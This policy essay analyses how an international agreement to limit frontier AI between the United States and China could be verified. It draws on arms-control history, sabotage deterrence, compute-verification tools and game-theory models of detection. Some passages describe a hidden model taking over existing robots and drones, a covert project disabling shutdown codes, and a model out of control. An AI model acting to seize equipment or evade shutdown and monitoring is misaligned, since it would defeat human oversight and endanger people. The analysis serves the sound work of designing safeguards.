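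### Would others see an industrial build-up?

In July 2026, readers debated this point in the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040: Plan A*. Some preferred a deal in which the great powers would dismantle the chip industry. The Plan A team objected that even a modest hidden stock of chips might then give a real advantage.

One reader was less worried, arguing that in a world without advanced chips and robots, even a very capable hidden AI would have to build robots, then better robots, then chip factories and drone armies. Others would see this and bomb it. The reader put the chance that espionage would uncover such a project at over 70 percent, and expected most of its chips to fail within about five years. The reader accepted one exception, an AI so capable that it could produce an unbeatable army in a basement.

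The reader thought Plan A offered less protection, because its economy would already be full of chips and robots. A hidden model smarter than any open one could work out how to move a few percent of the declared chips beyond its rivals' reach and use them to direct the existing robots and drones. Nobody would see a suspicious build-up, because the factories would already exist and be legal.

The Plan A team was mostly asking whether a hidden project could get ahead, while the reader was mostly asking what it could do once ahead. Dismantling the chip industry makes it easier for a hidden project to get ahead but harder for it to use its lead. Plan A does the reverse, because its huge open projects are hard to overtake but give a hidden project more equipment to seize. Monitors under Plan A would therefore need to watch for attempts to take over existing equipment as well as for new construction.

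### How the Allies hid Ultra

A cheat can also disguise the benefits of a secret. The Allies did this with Ultra, their name for the intelligence they got by breaking Enigma and other enemy ciphers. In the Mediterranean, the codebreakers often knew when an Axis supply convoy would sail and by what route. Before attacking, the British would fly an aircraft within sight of the convoy so that the enemy would blame air reconnaissance. Commanders were supposed to act on Ultra only if they could plausibly have learned the same thing another way.

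The Germans did notice the effects. Karl Dönitz, who commanded the German submarines, suspected more than once that the Allies were reading his signals, and ordered investigations. His experts blamed radar, direction-finding and spies, and reported that the cipher was secure. In 1943 American forces used decrypted messages to hunt the submarines that refuelled others at sea. The British feared that losses at these remote meeting places would reveal the secret, but the Germans kept using Enigma.

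A state with a secret model could use similar cover stories. It could credit a stolen document to a human agent, or a scientific discovery to one of its lawful models. In one respect this would be harder than it was for the Allies, because a wave of industrial failures in peacetime would attract more attention than a sunken convoy in wartime. The Allies also had to pass up some targets because they had no cover story, and a state that limited its use of the model in the same way would gain its advantage more slowly.

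### Two chances of detection, or one?

Suppose monitors have a 70 percent chance of detecting the training and a 60 percent chance of detecting the model's use. If the two chances are independent, a project escapes detection at both stages 0.3 × 0.4 = 12 percent of the time, so monitors catch 88 percent of projects. If whatever hides the training also hides the use, monitoring use catches no additional projects and the total stays at 70 percent.

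The truth probably lies in between. Monitors catch a share of 0.7 + 0.3*c* of projects, where *c* is their chance of detecting the use of a model whose training they missed. The 60 percent figure is an average over all projects, including careless ones that monitors would already have caught during training. Projects that escape detection at that stage tend to have the most loyal staff and the best-hidden sites, which also help to hide the model's use, so *c* is probably below 60 percent. If it is only 30 percent, monitors catch 79 percent of projects.

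The chances of detecting a model's training and detecting its use are closer to independent when the two leave different kinds of evidence. A state that hid its training by keeping chips out of the sales records has not hidden a missile test. But if it runs the model on the same hidden chips and uses it only for research, monitors must look for the same building and the same few people as before. Adding another team of analysts to study the same satellite pictures would not help much.

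### What can a state do if it finds out late?

Daley's warning about late detection applies fully here, because no inspector could confirm that the cheat had deleted every copy of the model. Daley therefore wants chips to report on a training run while it is under way, and a fast procedure for challenging anything suspicious.

Late detection helps little against a model already out of control. But if the injured state fears what its rival will do with the model, it may still be able to change its codes, repair its software, disperse its submarines and restart its own AI programme. It can also try to stop the rival from getting more chips, since copies of a model are of limited use without enough computing power to run them.

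A more aggressive response is sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) bases a system of deterrence on it, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after nuclear mutual assured destruction. If one state sought sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project before it could succeed. They would start with covert sabotage and escalate to open cyberattacks, then physical strikes on data centers, and finally threats against targets unconnected with AI. The main red line would be a large number of AIs doing fully automated AI research.

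Wildeford and Delaney argue that this would work much less well than nuclear deterrence. A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI research becomes automated gradually, and a rival can advance in steps too small to justify an attack. The attacker would also risk retaliation, and its leaders might prefer the danger of an American superintelligence to that of a nuclear war.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) adds that sabotage mostly causes delay. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they could notice interference and go back to an earlier saved version. Even Stuxnet probably reached only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have affected. MIRI also finds the plan circular, because states are supposed to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage, but without inspections they cannot tell when to carry out the threat. Critics at the RAND Corporation also objected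 that a state loses its AI programme whether it gives in or is attacked, so the threat gives it little reason to stop.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics that MAIM resembles the attacks on Iran's nuclear programme more than it resembles nuclear retaliation, so it can work even if the victim never learns who was responsible. They deny that red lines must be precise. Nobody knows exactly how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to bring a nuclear response, they point out, yet none has taken down the American power grid. They say most projections put the time from automated research to superintelligence at months or years, which leaves time for sabotage. They add that a rival that races anyway must spend money protecting its data centers, and that the threat of sabotage may steer it towards less dangerous methods. They also think the risk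 of a war over superintelligence comes from the race and would exist without MAIM.

The last reply is persuasive, but it does not show that sabotage would succeed. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney roughly estimates a 70 percent chance that China would expect a sole American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If China did expect this, Delaney gives a 60 percent chance that it would attack American AI development and delay it by at least six months, and if that happened, a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. On these estimates, the chance of all three is about 25 percent.

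The AI researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) were also divided on whether red lines for automated research could work. One thought that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it has to do with the danger that prompted it.

A simpler difficulty is that a saboteur has to know where a covert project is. Signs of a model's use might prove that it exists without revealing its location. If Dönitz had realised that the Allies were reading his signals, he still would not have known where the codebreakers worked. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, argue that a system based on threats of sabotage is stable only if states can see and disrupt each other's projects. Both conditions probably hold while the best models need many thousands of chips, but the first fails once a state has hidden its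 training. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) predicts that any such system would be temporary anyway, because better chips and algorithms will keep changing what it has to deter.

### Mutually assured compute destruction

Plan A has a punishment that does not depend on finding the hidden site. The AI Futures Project calls it mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would build its new data centers in a country such as Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would build its own in a country such as Canada. Each side's chips would also stop working unless they kept receiving codes from the other side. If the deal collapsed, each country could disable or destroy the computing power the other had added since signing, with less risk of war than firing missiles at the other's territory would carry.

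This would stop the cheater from running the hidden model on the much larger stock of lawful chips, which would make late detection more useful. The covert project could still use its own chips.

But the response would have to be extremely fast. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* points out that Plan A holds back software while the world's stock of chips grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If the deal broke down, a software feedback loop that would have taken a year in 2030 might take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Before anyone destroyed its data centers, the cheat could also send its model and methods elsewhere, disable the shutdown codes, or fly in troops to defend the sites.

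Forethought worries most about whether the injured state would carry out the punishment. The fear of retaliation that deters nuclear attacks could also deter a state from punishing a violation, because the violator would destroy the punishing state's data centers in return. China would have a particular reason to hesitate. Under Plan A, it would have a little over half as much computing power as the United States by 2040, but only about a tenth as much if both sides lost everything except the older chips they had kept in storage. To prevent a quick recovery, the two might also have to destroy each other's chip factories and robots, and with them most of the economy.

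Kokotajlo accepts that the cost of the punishment would be enormous and considers this an advantage. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he says that governments would be tempted to use a cheap punishment in trade disputes, but would bear the cost of an expensive one to prevent something worse. He concedes that if a project looked dangerous but would probably turn out fine, the others might not go through with the punishment. To detect violations in declared data centers, he relies on a public record of research activity, updated in real time, because a company inspected once a month could do as it liked between inspections. But this record would not cover undeclared chips.

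Plan A also does not settle who decides when a violation is bad enough. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes the plan for describing the means of destruction in detail but including almost no procedures for making decisions. Each government would have to judge for itself, perhaps within hours, whether some odd intrusions and an unexpected scientific result justified wrecking both economies.

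### When does late detection allow a lower standard for training?

Late detection should count towards an agreement's standard only if it would lead to a response that works. Suppose the parties want to stop 95 percent of violations before they do serious harm, and that detecting the training always allows them to do so. Let *u* be the chance that, after missing the training, they detect the use of the model and stop it in time. They then need to detect the training with probability at least 1 − 0.05/(1 − *u*).

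| Chance of stopping the violation after missed training (*u*) | Required chance of detecting the training |
|---|---|
| 0% | 95% |
| 30% | 93% |
| 60% | 88% |
| 90% | 50% |

If monitors have a 60 percent chance of detecting the exploitation, but only half of those detections lead to an effective response, *u* is 30 percent. That lowers the required chance of detecting the training by only two percentage points, and *u* has to be very high to lower it much.

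Watching for the model's use could give enough warning if the cheat needed a large industrial build-up. Suppose the cheat's new weapons take two years to build, satellites spot the factory after six months, and the defenders need nine months to protect their forces. The defenders then finish nine months before the weapons are ready, even if they never find the model. This works only if they are willing to act on the evidence and the factory can't pass for a civilian plant.

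A cyberattack on command networks might leave no such interval, because the first clear sign could be the attack itself. The parties could improve their chances by testing their own networks regularly and by inspecting inference on declared chips, which would make it harder to run a secret model there. A state that mainly fears losing control of a model should set *u* close to zero and therefore require the monitoring of training to meet almost the full 95 percent.

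## What does demanding near-certain detection cost?

Even if the stakes justify near-certain detection, it may require more access than the inspected state will agree to give. A government that insists on this standard could therefore end up with no agreement, and know less about its rival than it would have under an agreement with more modest verification.

### Why states with nothing to hide refuse inspectors

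Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why rivals seldom agree to limit their weapons, even though both could save money by arming less and each could prove its compliance by letting the other look around. Their explanation is that inspectors looking for banned weapons also learn other things, such as how best to attack the base they are visiting.

In their model, one state might arm and another monitors it. The monitoring state needs enough access to make detection likely enough to deter cheating. But if the access reveals too much, the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. If deterring cheating requires that much access, no agreement is possible.

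The more a government could gain by cheating, the higher the chance of detection needed to deter it. In a simplified calculation, suppose the government gains *G* if its cheating goes undetected and loses *L* if it is caught. Cheating has no expected benefit if the chance of detection is at least *G*/(*G* + *L*). That is 50 percent when the gain equals the loss, 90 percent when the gain is nine times as large, and 99 percent when it is 99 times as large. A government that thinks a hidden training run would be decisive therefore has reason to demand near-certain detection. But its rival can't safely reveal any more than it could when the stakes were lower.

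Coe and Vaynman find that two states could always reach a deal if inspections revealed only whether each state was complying, even when cheating would bring a decisive new capability. An honest state that learned of the cheating immediately would be about as well off as if it had never signed. The result assumes that monitors check often enough that a state is unlikely to cheat successfully between checks. It is also less reassuring for an AI halt, because the honest state would need time to restart its own programme.

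Iraq shows how the trade-off can defeat inspections. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The security service that had hidden the programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, whose palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work. Inspecting the service or the palaces would have helped anyone planning a coup. The United States was supporting such plans, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials mostly took Iraq's obstruction as a sign of guilt.

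In the early 1930s, Britain opposed inspections of land and air forces partly because they would have exposed its military weakness, which a minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it. The naval treaties avoided this problem because spies and newspapers could follow the construction of a battleship without inspections.

In the first round of talks on intermediate-range missiles, the United States proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then dropped the demand after concluding that it could not let Soviet inspectors into its own most sensitive plants. The eventual treaty gave inspectors narrower access. At a missile factory, they could use a sensor to check whether a departing missile was of the banned type without learning the details of permitted ones. American officials accepted these rules knowing that the Soviet Union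 could hide some violations.

### Where do AI data centers fall?

Some technologies make the trade-off worse than others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) assesses 24 military technologies by how easily an observer can tell their military uses from their civilian ones, and by how widely armed forces and the economy use them. Inspectors need closer access when the uses look alike, and that access reveals more secrets when the technology is widely used.

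Nuclear technology has only the first problem. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside, but they learn little about the country's tanks or aircraft. When West German officials discussed nuclear inspections with the United States in 1967, they worried about industrial espionage in the nuclear industry and raised no wider military risk.

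Satellites had both problems by the 1970s. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and both armed forces and businesses had come to depend on satellites. Negotiations to ban anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of these two problems the "dead zone" for arms control, and expect AI to be in it. They suggest that states regulate how such technologies are used instead of who has them, although states could then respond only after the damage is done.

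Their forecast is mainly about military AI systems, whose purpose may be visible only in their code. A data center is easier to see, but it is hard to tell what it is used for. Daley points out that the same cluster may serve researchers, paying customers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces. An inspector checking the size of a training run could learn how quickly the country can mobilise its chips, where its bottlenecks are and how a leading laboratory organises its work, details that would also help a saboteur.

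An agreement can avoid the first problem by covering models regardless of their purpose. If states must declare every training run above a threshold, inspectors need to measure the run but don't have to decide whether it is civilian or military. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option for the interwar years, a ban on making any motorised vehicles, civilian or military. That ban would have been very expensive, whereas declaring a training run costs comparatively little.

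Ignoring purpose does not protect the other secrets in the building. To protect those, Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. Data centers that did only commercial work would be more like civilian nuclear plants, which are hard to interpret from outside but fairly safe to open to inspectors. Separating commercial from military work gets harder as armed forces rely more on the same chips and models as everyone else.

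### How doubt raises the standard

Daley argues that these problems make each other worse. A state that fears spying restricts what inspectors may see, which leaves doubt about its compliance. Politicians and officials in the other country, whose approval the agreement needs, cite that doubt to demand a higher standard. The higher standard requires more access, which increases the fear of spying.

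Better technology can speed up this loop. Software that detects a forbidden training run in power readings might also reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's chips are. The inspected state also has to consider what its rival could learn from the stored readings with the software available in five years. So it may refuse a more capable monitor even if it needs no more access than the old one.

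The test-ban talks of 1963 are an early example. Suppose, using invented figures, that the Soviet Union had 50 suspicious tremors a year and that five were secret tests. If inspectors chose tremors at random and always recognised a test, the three visits a year that Khrushchev offered would have had a 28 percent chance of catching at least one test, and the seven the Americans wanted would have had a 55 percent chance. Neither number of visits would have made detection nearly certain. Without a ban, both countries could legally test underground, and they did so for more than 25 years.

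The political scientist Nancy Gallagher argues in her history of nuclear verification that no measurement could have settled such disputes. In Daley's summary of her argument, instruments have known limits, but politicians decide how much of the remaining risk to accept. Opponents of a test ban stressed that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. This was physically possible, but they tended to assume favourable geology and flawless construction. Supporters stressed how difficult it would be and what would happen to a state that was caught. Daley expects similar arguments over AI, with some objections exposing real defects and others intended to defeat the agreement.

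Coe and Vaynman think domestic politics is less fundamental. They argue that hawks can block agreements only because the trade-off prevents the other side from offering inspections that would satisfy the hawks. Both accounts could be right about 1963, since the Soviet Union did fear spying and some American critics would probably have opposed an agreement however many inspections it allowed.

Panda and McKeon accept that governments cannot ignore the worst case when a technology is very dangerous. Fear of a Soviet first strike never entirely left American planning. But they advise designers of AI verification not to plan around worst cases, and say the main obstacles to nuclear verification were political. A standard based on the worst imaginable cheating could be raised indefinitely, because someone can always imagine a better-hidden project.

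For example, in 2002 American analysts concluded almost entirely by presumption that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons. They knew Iraq was skilled at concealment, so the lack of direct evidence did not surprise them. A clean inspection does little to reassure analysts who reason this way. But the analysts had reason to be suspicious, because nobody had detected Iraq's earlier programme for a decade. It is more sensible to give the worst case a probability than to treat it as a fact.

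More sensitive monitoring also tends to produce more false alarms. If an honest state is checked once a year with a 5 percent false alarm rate, the ceiling the IAEA set itself in the early 1980s, it has a 40 percent chance of at least one false accusation in ten years. If the checks are monthly, to catch violations sooner, and their errors are independent, the chance is 46 percent in the first year. Coe and Vaynman note that false alarms make agreements harder to sustain, because a state may be punished even when it complies. Investigators can clear up many false alarms, but only if the accused state grants even more access.

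Daley has two main proposals for slowing the loop. Monitoring systems should separate findings about compliance from all other information, and let the inspected state check what they collected and kept. Experts should test claimed methods of evasion under conditions agreed beforehand, so that opponents cannot raise a new technical dispute each time a deal comes close. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but nobody has shown that the approach would work across a whole agreement against a hostile state.

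### How close are the tools to near-certainty?

Harack and colleagues forecast, using pessimistic assumptions, that states could verify rules on data-center computing within about five years. They assumed that developers could train large models across many scattered data centers with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms might improve rapidly, that armed forces and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work, and that treaties might have to cover that work. Their plan needs purpose-built devices in the data centers, plus a separate facility that both sides have checked, where computers can test compliance without revealing the underlying data.

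They were less hopeful about AI in weapons, where they expected only limited verification even after five years. An agreement can be verifiable without near-certain detection. Harack and colleagues describe every verification tool as imperfect and recommend using several together.

Recomputation is one of the better-developed verification methods of 2026. Recording devices keep a fingerprint of the data entering and leaving a cluster, and the operator declares which model did the work. Verifiers choose pieces of work at random, repeat them on computers they trust and compare the results. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper, describes such a system that could distinguish inference from training and confirm that a data center runs only approved models.

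Random sampling can detect false declarations with near certainty. If one in a thousand pieces of work is falsely declared, checking 3,000 at random has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, and checking 6,000 has a nearly 99.8 percent chance. But sampling covers only work that appears in the records, and a cheat would try to keep secret training out of them by tampering with the recorder or smuggling data out another way. Recomputation also cannot detect undeclared sites, so other layers of verification have to find those.

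*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), FAR.AI's account of a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, describes how developed this method and its alternatives were.

| Method | What researchers have shown | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputation | A prototype copes with chips that give slightly different answers to the same input | Use at the scale of a data center |
| Secure chips that report what they run | Some existing chips can prove which code and model they have loaded | Strong protection against physical tampering, and support for the largest models |
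| Zero-knowledge proofs, which confirm a computation without revealing its contents | Proofs that a model produced a given output | Enough speed to keep up with the most powerful models |
| Power and other physical sensors | Early work on telling types of work apart | Proof that a hostile operator cannot fool them |

Most of these demonstrations check inference, but an agreement like the one Daley describes depends on evidence about training, such as how much computation a run used. The workshop account lists that kind of evidence as a direction for future research.

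The hardware trials are also small. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* says the company is building a pilot recomputation system on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing is testing verification methods on racks of H100 servers, and a government-funded team tries to defeat those methods and publishes both the failures and the successes. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses how to record a whole cluster's traffic, but leaves open how to check that the declared work obeys the rules.

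Physical sensors are attractive because they reveal little about the work itself. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements from an H200 that include training hidden inside declared inference, the kind of cheating an agreement would have to catch. But coarse measurements leave gaps, as they did for inspectors at large plutonium plants. If sensors could account for all but 1 percent of the work at a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, the missing work would equal the output of 1,000 H100s. In a year, those chips could perform about 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, more than ten times the limit on training runs in MIRI's draft treaty.

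The field is young, so more money and people could bring quick progress. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a workshop of about 40 people as the first of its kind on verifying AI treaties. But a government that demanded near-certain detection today would be asking for something nobody has demonstrated for training at one large data center, let alone for a whole country.

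### The case against any agreement

Some critics see these difficulties as a reason not to negotiate at all. Dodge and Hochberg, writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, object to counting and capping AI, in a section that they disclose Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote. They also argue that a weak deal would favour the side that cheated, because American courts and agencies would make American companies obey, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. They say China is behind in models and chips, so it would gain from any agreement that slowed the United States while China kept going.

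An August paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026) adds that American governments overlook violations to protect the negotiating process, and keep to an agreement long after the other side has stopped. Dodge and Hochberg cite the Versailles Treaty, which limited German forces after the First World War. The other parties knew Germany was violating it but lacked the will to act. Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to move as fast as possible and deny China advanced chips and the tools to make them, rather than seek an agreement. They cite estimates that American and allied control of these supplies will be useful for another five to ten years.

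The argument about unequal compliance is strong, especially if the parties rely on their own spies, because foreign observers can learn more about an open society. According to Coe and Vaynman, American officials thought so during the Cold War, which is why they wanted inspections and the Soviet Union resisted them. But this is a reason to insist on some access, not necessarily to avoid agreements. The United States also has far more chips among which to hide a project, so China has grounds for suspicion too.

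The historical examples are less persuasive as arguments about detection. British officials thought that close supervision of Germany worked while it lasted, and the later violations were known. More certain detection would not have created the will to respond to them. American governments do not always ignore violations, since the United States left the INF Treaty over one far too small to threaten its ability to retaliate.

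Rejecting an agreement also means giving up the information it could provide about China's AI development. Export controls may slow that development, but they do not require China to tell anyone about its largest training runs. An American government that fears a decisive Chinese breakthrough would still have to rely on spies and satellites for warning.

### Strict, looser or none?

A strict agreement would be safest if both sides accepted it and it worked. A looser one would miss more violations but might be possible years earlier. With no agreement, each side would keep guessing about the other, and neither could easily slow down.

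Whether the looser agreement is better than none depends on what it limits. If it only requires states to declare large runs, an honest state can keep developing AI at full speed. That state may miss a hidden project, but it could have missed the same project without the agreement. The agreement gives it some warning, but its own declarations reveal information to others, and it may gain some false confidence.

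A loosely verified halt is riskier, because a hidden project too slow to overtake an active rival could still overtake a rival that had stopped. Such a halt could be worse than no agreement for a state that mainly fears being overtaken, but a state that mainly fears losing control of AI might still prefer it to no agreement, because one small hidden project could be less dangerous than several large projects run openly.

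Negotiators also have to weigh a looser agreement they could sign now against a strict one they might not get. Suppose a government estimates the chance of a disastrous surprise at 30 percent with no agreement, 10 percent with the looser one and 2 percent with the strict one. If it has only one attempt, and failing would leave it with no agreement, holding out for the strict one makes sense only if the chance of getting it is above about 71 percent. If the looser agreement reduced the danger only to 25 percent, that threshold would fall to about 18 percent. If the looser agreement raised the danger above 30 percent, as a badly verified halt might, the government should refuse it even with no chance of a strict one.

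Governments can sometimes tighten an agreement later. The United States and the Soviet Union relied on their own satellites for verification in 1972 and admitted each other's missile inspectors 15 years afterwards. Waiting could be riskier with AI, because a state could use the early, loosely monitored years to hide chips that inspectors would then struggle to find.

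## How should the standard be set when nobody knows whether a secret gain would be decisive?

Governments may have to choose a verification standard before anyone knows whether a hidden training run would be decisive. They can still judge a standard by two separate tests. The deterrence test is whether a rival would expect to lose by cheating. The protection test is how much harm to expect, given that the rival might cheat anyway. An agreement can pass one and fail the other. All the numbers below, including those from published models, are illustrative and serve only to show which assumptions matter.

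### Would cheating pay?

As in the earlier calculation about inspections, cheating has no expected benefit if the chance of detection, *p*, is at least *G*/(*G* + *S*). Here *G* is the gain from success and *S* the penalty if caught, both compared with keeping the agreement. With a penalty of 10, a gain of 10 requires a 50 percent chance of detection, and a gain of 100 requires 91 percent. Raising the penalty to 100 lowers the requirement for a gain of 100 to 50 percent. A heavier penalty can therefore substitute for better detection when the inspected state will not allow more access.

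In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) applies this reasoning to a pause in AI development by two rival countries. In the main example, each country assigns a value of 2.5 to a pause that both keep, 3.2 to a successful secret advance and 1.0 to an open race. If monitors catch one country cheating in time, the other restarts development and both are back in the race. A country that cheats therefore gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it is caught in time, so a 32 percent chance of such detection is enough to deter cheating.

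That is a very low standard for a pause in frontier AI, and a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Cutting that to 5 percent would take about eight times as much monitoring. By Gan's figures, this would cost each country 6.7, but cooperation is worth only 1.5 more than racing. If each country spent that entire 1.5 on monitoring, the chance of detection would be about 49 percent. A government could accept odds like these if it knew its rival's gains and losses and trusted the rival to act on them, but it would want a higher chance of detection if it might have misjudged the rival.

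A decisive gain also weakens the penalty, because a state that can impose its will on everyone who would enforce sanctions has little reason to fear them. Suppose *G* and *S* are both 100, and monitors have a 90 percent chance of exposing the project eventually but only a 30 percent chance of doing so before the cheat's lead is secure. Cheating would have an expected value of −80 if late exposure still cancelled the gain and brought the full penalty, but +40 if a secure lead made the cheat immune. The *p* in the formula must therefore count only detection that comes early enough for the penalty to work.

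### How much harm would get through?

For the protection test, let *q* be the chance that the rival cheats during some period and *d* the chance that a successful violation is decisive. Let *D* be the harm if it is decisive, *L* the harm if it is not, and *T* the expected harm that the government will tolerate. The agreement passes if

*q*(1 − *p*)[*dD* + (1 − *d*)*L*] ≤ *T*

In this example, an ordinary violation does one unit of harm, so *L* is 1, and a decisive one does a thousand times as much. If *q* is 20 percent and *T* is 1, the required detection probability is about 55 percent when *d* is 1 percent, 95 percent when *d* is 10 percent, and 99 percent when *d* is 50 percent.

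The required detection rate changes most when *d* is small. If *d* is below about 0.4 percent, the agreement passes even with no detection. People who put *d* at 1 percent therefore want a very different agreement from people who put it at 10 percent, though both think a decisive outcome unlikely. Above 10 percent, the required rate rises by only a few points, but those points are hard to achieve, because going from 95 to 99 percent means missing one violation in a hundred instead of one in twenty. The estimate of *D* matters just as much. If a decisive violation were only a hundred times worse than an ordinary one, a *d* of 10 percent would require a detection rate of about 54 percent.

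The value of *p* must also be realistic. Baker and colleagues point out that a rational cheat will choose the route where it is least likely to be caught, so a verification system's chance of catching it is roughly that of the system's weakest part. Inspectors who would catch 99 percent of violations in declared data centers and 40 percent of those elsewhere should assume that *p* is near 40 percent.

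The two tests are connected, because better detection also makes cheating less likely. Suppose the penalty is 10, and the 20 percent chance of cheating consists of a 10 percent chance that the rival would cheat for a gain of 10, a 7 percent chance that it would cheat for a gain of 100, and a 3 percent chance that nothing would deter it, perhaps because its leaders are sure nobody will find the project. Then *q*, the chance of cheating, falls to 10 percent once detection reaches 50 percent, and to 3 percent once it reaches 91 percent.

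| Chance that success is decisive (*d*) | Detection needed if *q* stays at 20% | Detection needed if *q* falls as detection improves |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 55% | 50% |
| 10% | 95% | 90% |
| 50% | 99% | 93% |

Deterrence makes the standard easier to meet in every row. The effect may be smaller in practice, because the rivals that still cheat will tend to be those with the best hiding places, against whom *p* is lower. A rival that expects a decisive gain also has a larger *G*, so *q* is likely to be higher when *d* is higher. Deterrence also depends on how likely a rival thinks it is to be caught, so a good intelligence source that is kept secret protects the country that has it but does not discourage cheating.

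### Tolerable compared with what?

A government can judge whether its tolerance *T* is reasonable by comparing it with the harm it should expect if it refuses to sign. Suppose that without an agreement there is a 60 percent chance that the rival pursues a secret breakthrough, and spies have a 30 percent chance of exposing it in time. With *d* at 10 percent, the expected harm is about 42. An agreement to declare training runs would reduce this to about 10, even if it detected only half of violations and *q* stayed at 20 percent. That is ten times the tolerance assumed above, but a government that rejected the agreement for this reason would be accepting about four times as much expected harm.

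A loosely verified halt could be worse than no agreement. If the halt raised *d* from 10 to 50 percent, the expected harm would be about 50, compared with 42 with no agreement.

Many governments would also have to consider the danger from their own AI. In simulations based on a scenario from the AI Futures Project, Gan puts the chance of catastrophe at 80 percent if both countries race, 27 percent if both first pause for a year to do safety research, and 7 percent if they pause for two years. These figures assume that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other's programme. Without that assumption, the chance is 99 percent with a race and 79 percent with a two-year pause. The amount of inspection a pause justifies therefore depends heavily on what happens after it.

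### Is mutual restraint rational?

If states had good reason to restrain themselves, *q* would be low and moderate detection might be enough. Martin and Kelly argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026) that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. They add in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026) that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that others can verify and independently audit.

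Root's RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) also uses game theory but reaches a gloomier result. It starts from a prisoner's dilemma that the two countries play once. Cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage.

The disagreement is about how governments rank the outcomes. In a prisoner's dilemma, each country does best by racing while the other holds back, and it races whatever it expects the other to do. In a stag hunt, named for hunters who can catch a rabbit alone but a stag only together, each country does best if both hold back, and races only if it fears that the other will. Boris Babic and Brian Wong argued in Fortune (2026) that AI competition looks more like a stag hunt than a race. Katzke and Futerman take a similar view of superintelligence because they think a race would risk war, loss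 of control and an extreme concentration of power at home.

In Gan's main example, a country that advances alone has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. An unopposed advance is worth 3.2, more than the 2.5 from mutual restraint, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the chance of catastrophe rose above 34 percent and nothing else changed, a secret advance would be worth less than mutual restraint, and the game would become a stag hunt.

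Even then, whether restraint was rational would depend on what the rival did. With a 40 percent chance of catastrophe, a country should hold back only if it is at least two-thirds confident that the other will. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues more generally that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. Verification would then have to provide that confidence, which may be less demanding than making every violation unprofitable.

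Martin and Kelly's conclusion therefore depends on what leaders believe. A government that expects to keep control of its AI will see a larger prize and a smaller danger than one that doesn't, and the two governments may disagree about whether they can keep control. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a newsletter essay from KU Leuven, makes the more limited claim that a moratorium serves a state's own interest under specific conditions, and treats whether those conditions hold today as a separate question. Gan adds that even when monitoring is good enough to support a pause, a race remains a possible equilibrium, since each side will race if it expects the other to. The tools for verifying a pause are also still unproven. Martin and Kelly give a good reason to negotiate, but a government should not set *q* near zero because of it.

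### Expected values and worst cases

The protection test weighs each outcome by its probability, and so does Gan's model, since it assumes that governments are indifferent between a gamble and its average result. Many people think this is the wrong way to treat a threat to national survival. A government can allow for some of that concern by choosing a larger *D*, or it could use a different rule.

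The next table compares three options under the same assumptions as before, but adds the harm from exposing secrets to inspectors. That harm is set at 1 for a looser agreement that detects half of violations and 20 for a strict one that detects 99 percent. Both agreements require only that states declare their runs.

| Option | Harm if success is decisive | Harm if it is not | Expected harm if *d* is 10% |
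|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 420 | 0.4 | 42 |
| Looser agreement | 101 | 1.1 | 11 |
| Strict agreement | 22 | 20 | 20 |

A government that assumes the worst about decisiveness would choose the strict agreement. One that minimises expected harm would choose the looser agreement for any *d* between about 0.2 and 19 percent. It therefore only needs to know which side of 19 percent *d* is on, but the evidence doesn't settle that. The five-step chain from a hidden run to a decisive advantage gave a *d* of about one-third, which favours the strict agreement, but somewhat more doubt about each step would favour the looser one. The threshold also depends on how much harm the inspectors' access would do. If the harm from strict inspection were 50 instead of 20, strict inspection would be worth having only if *d* were above 50 percent.

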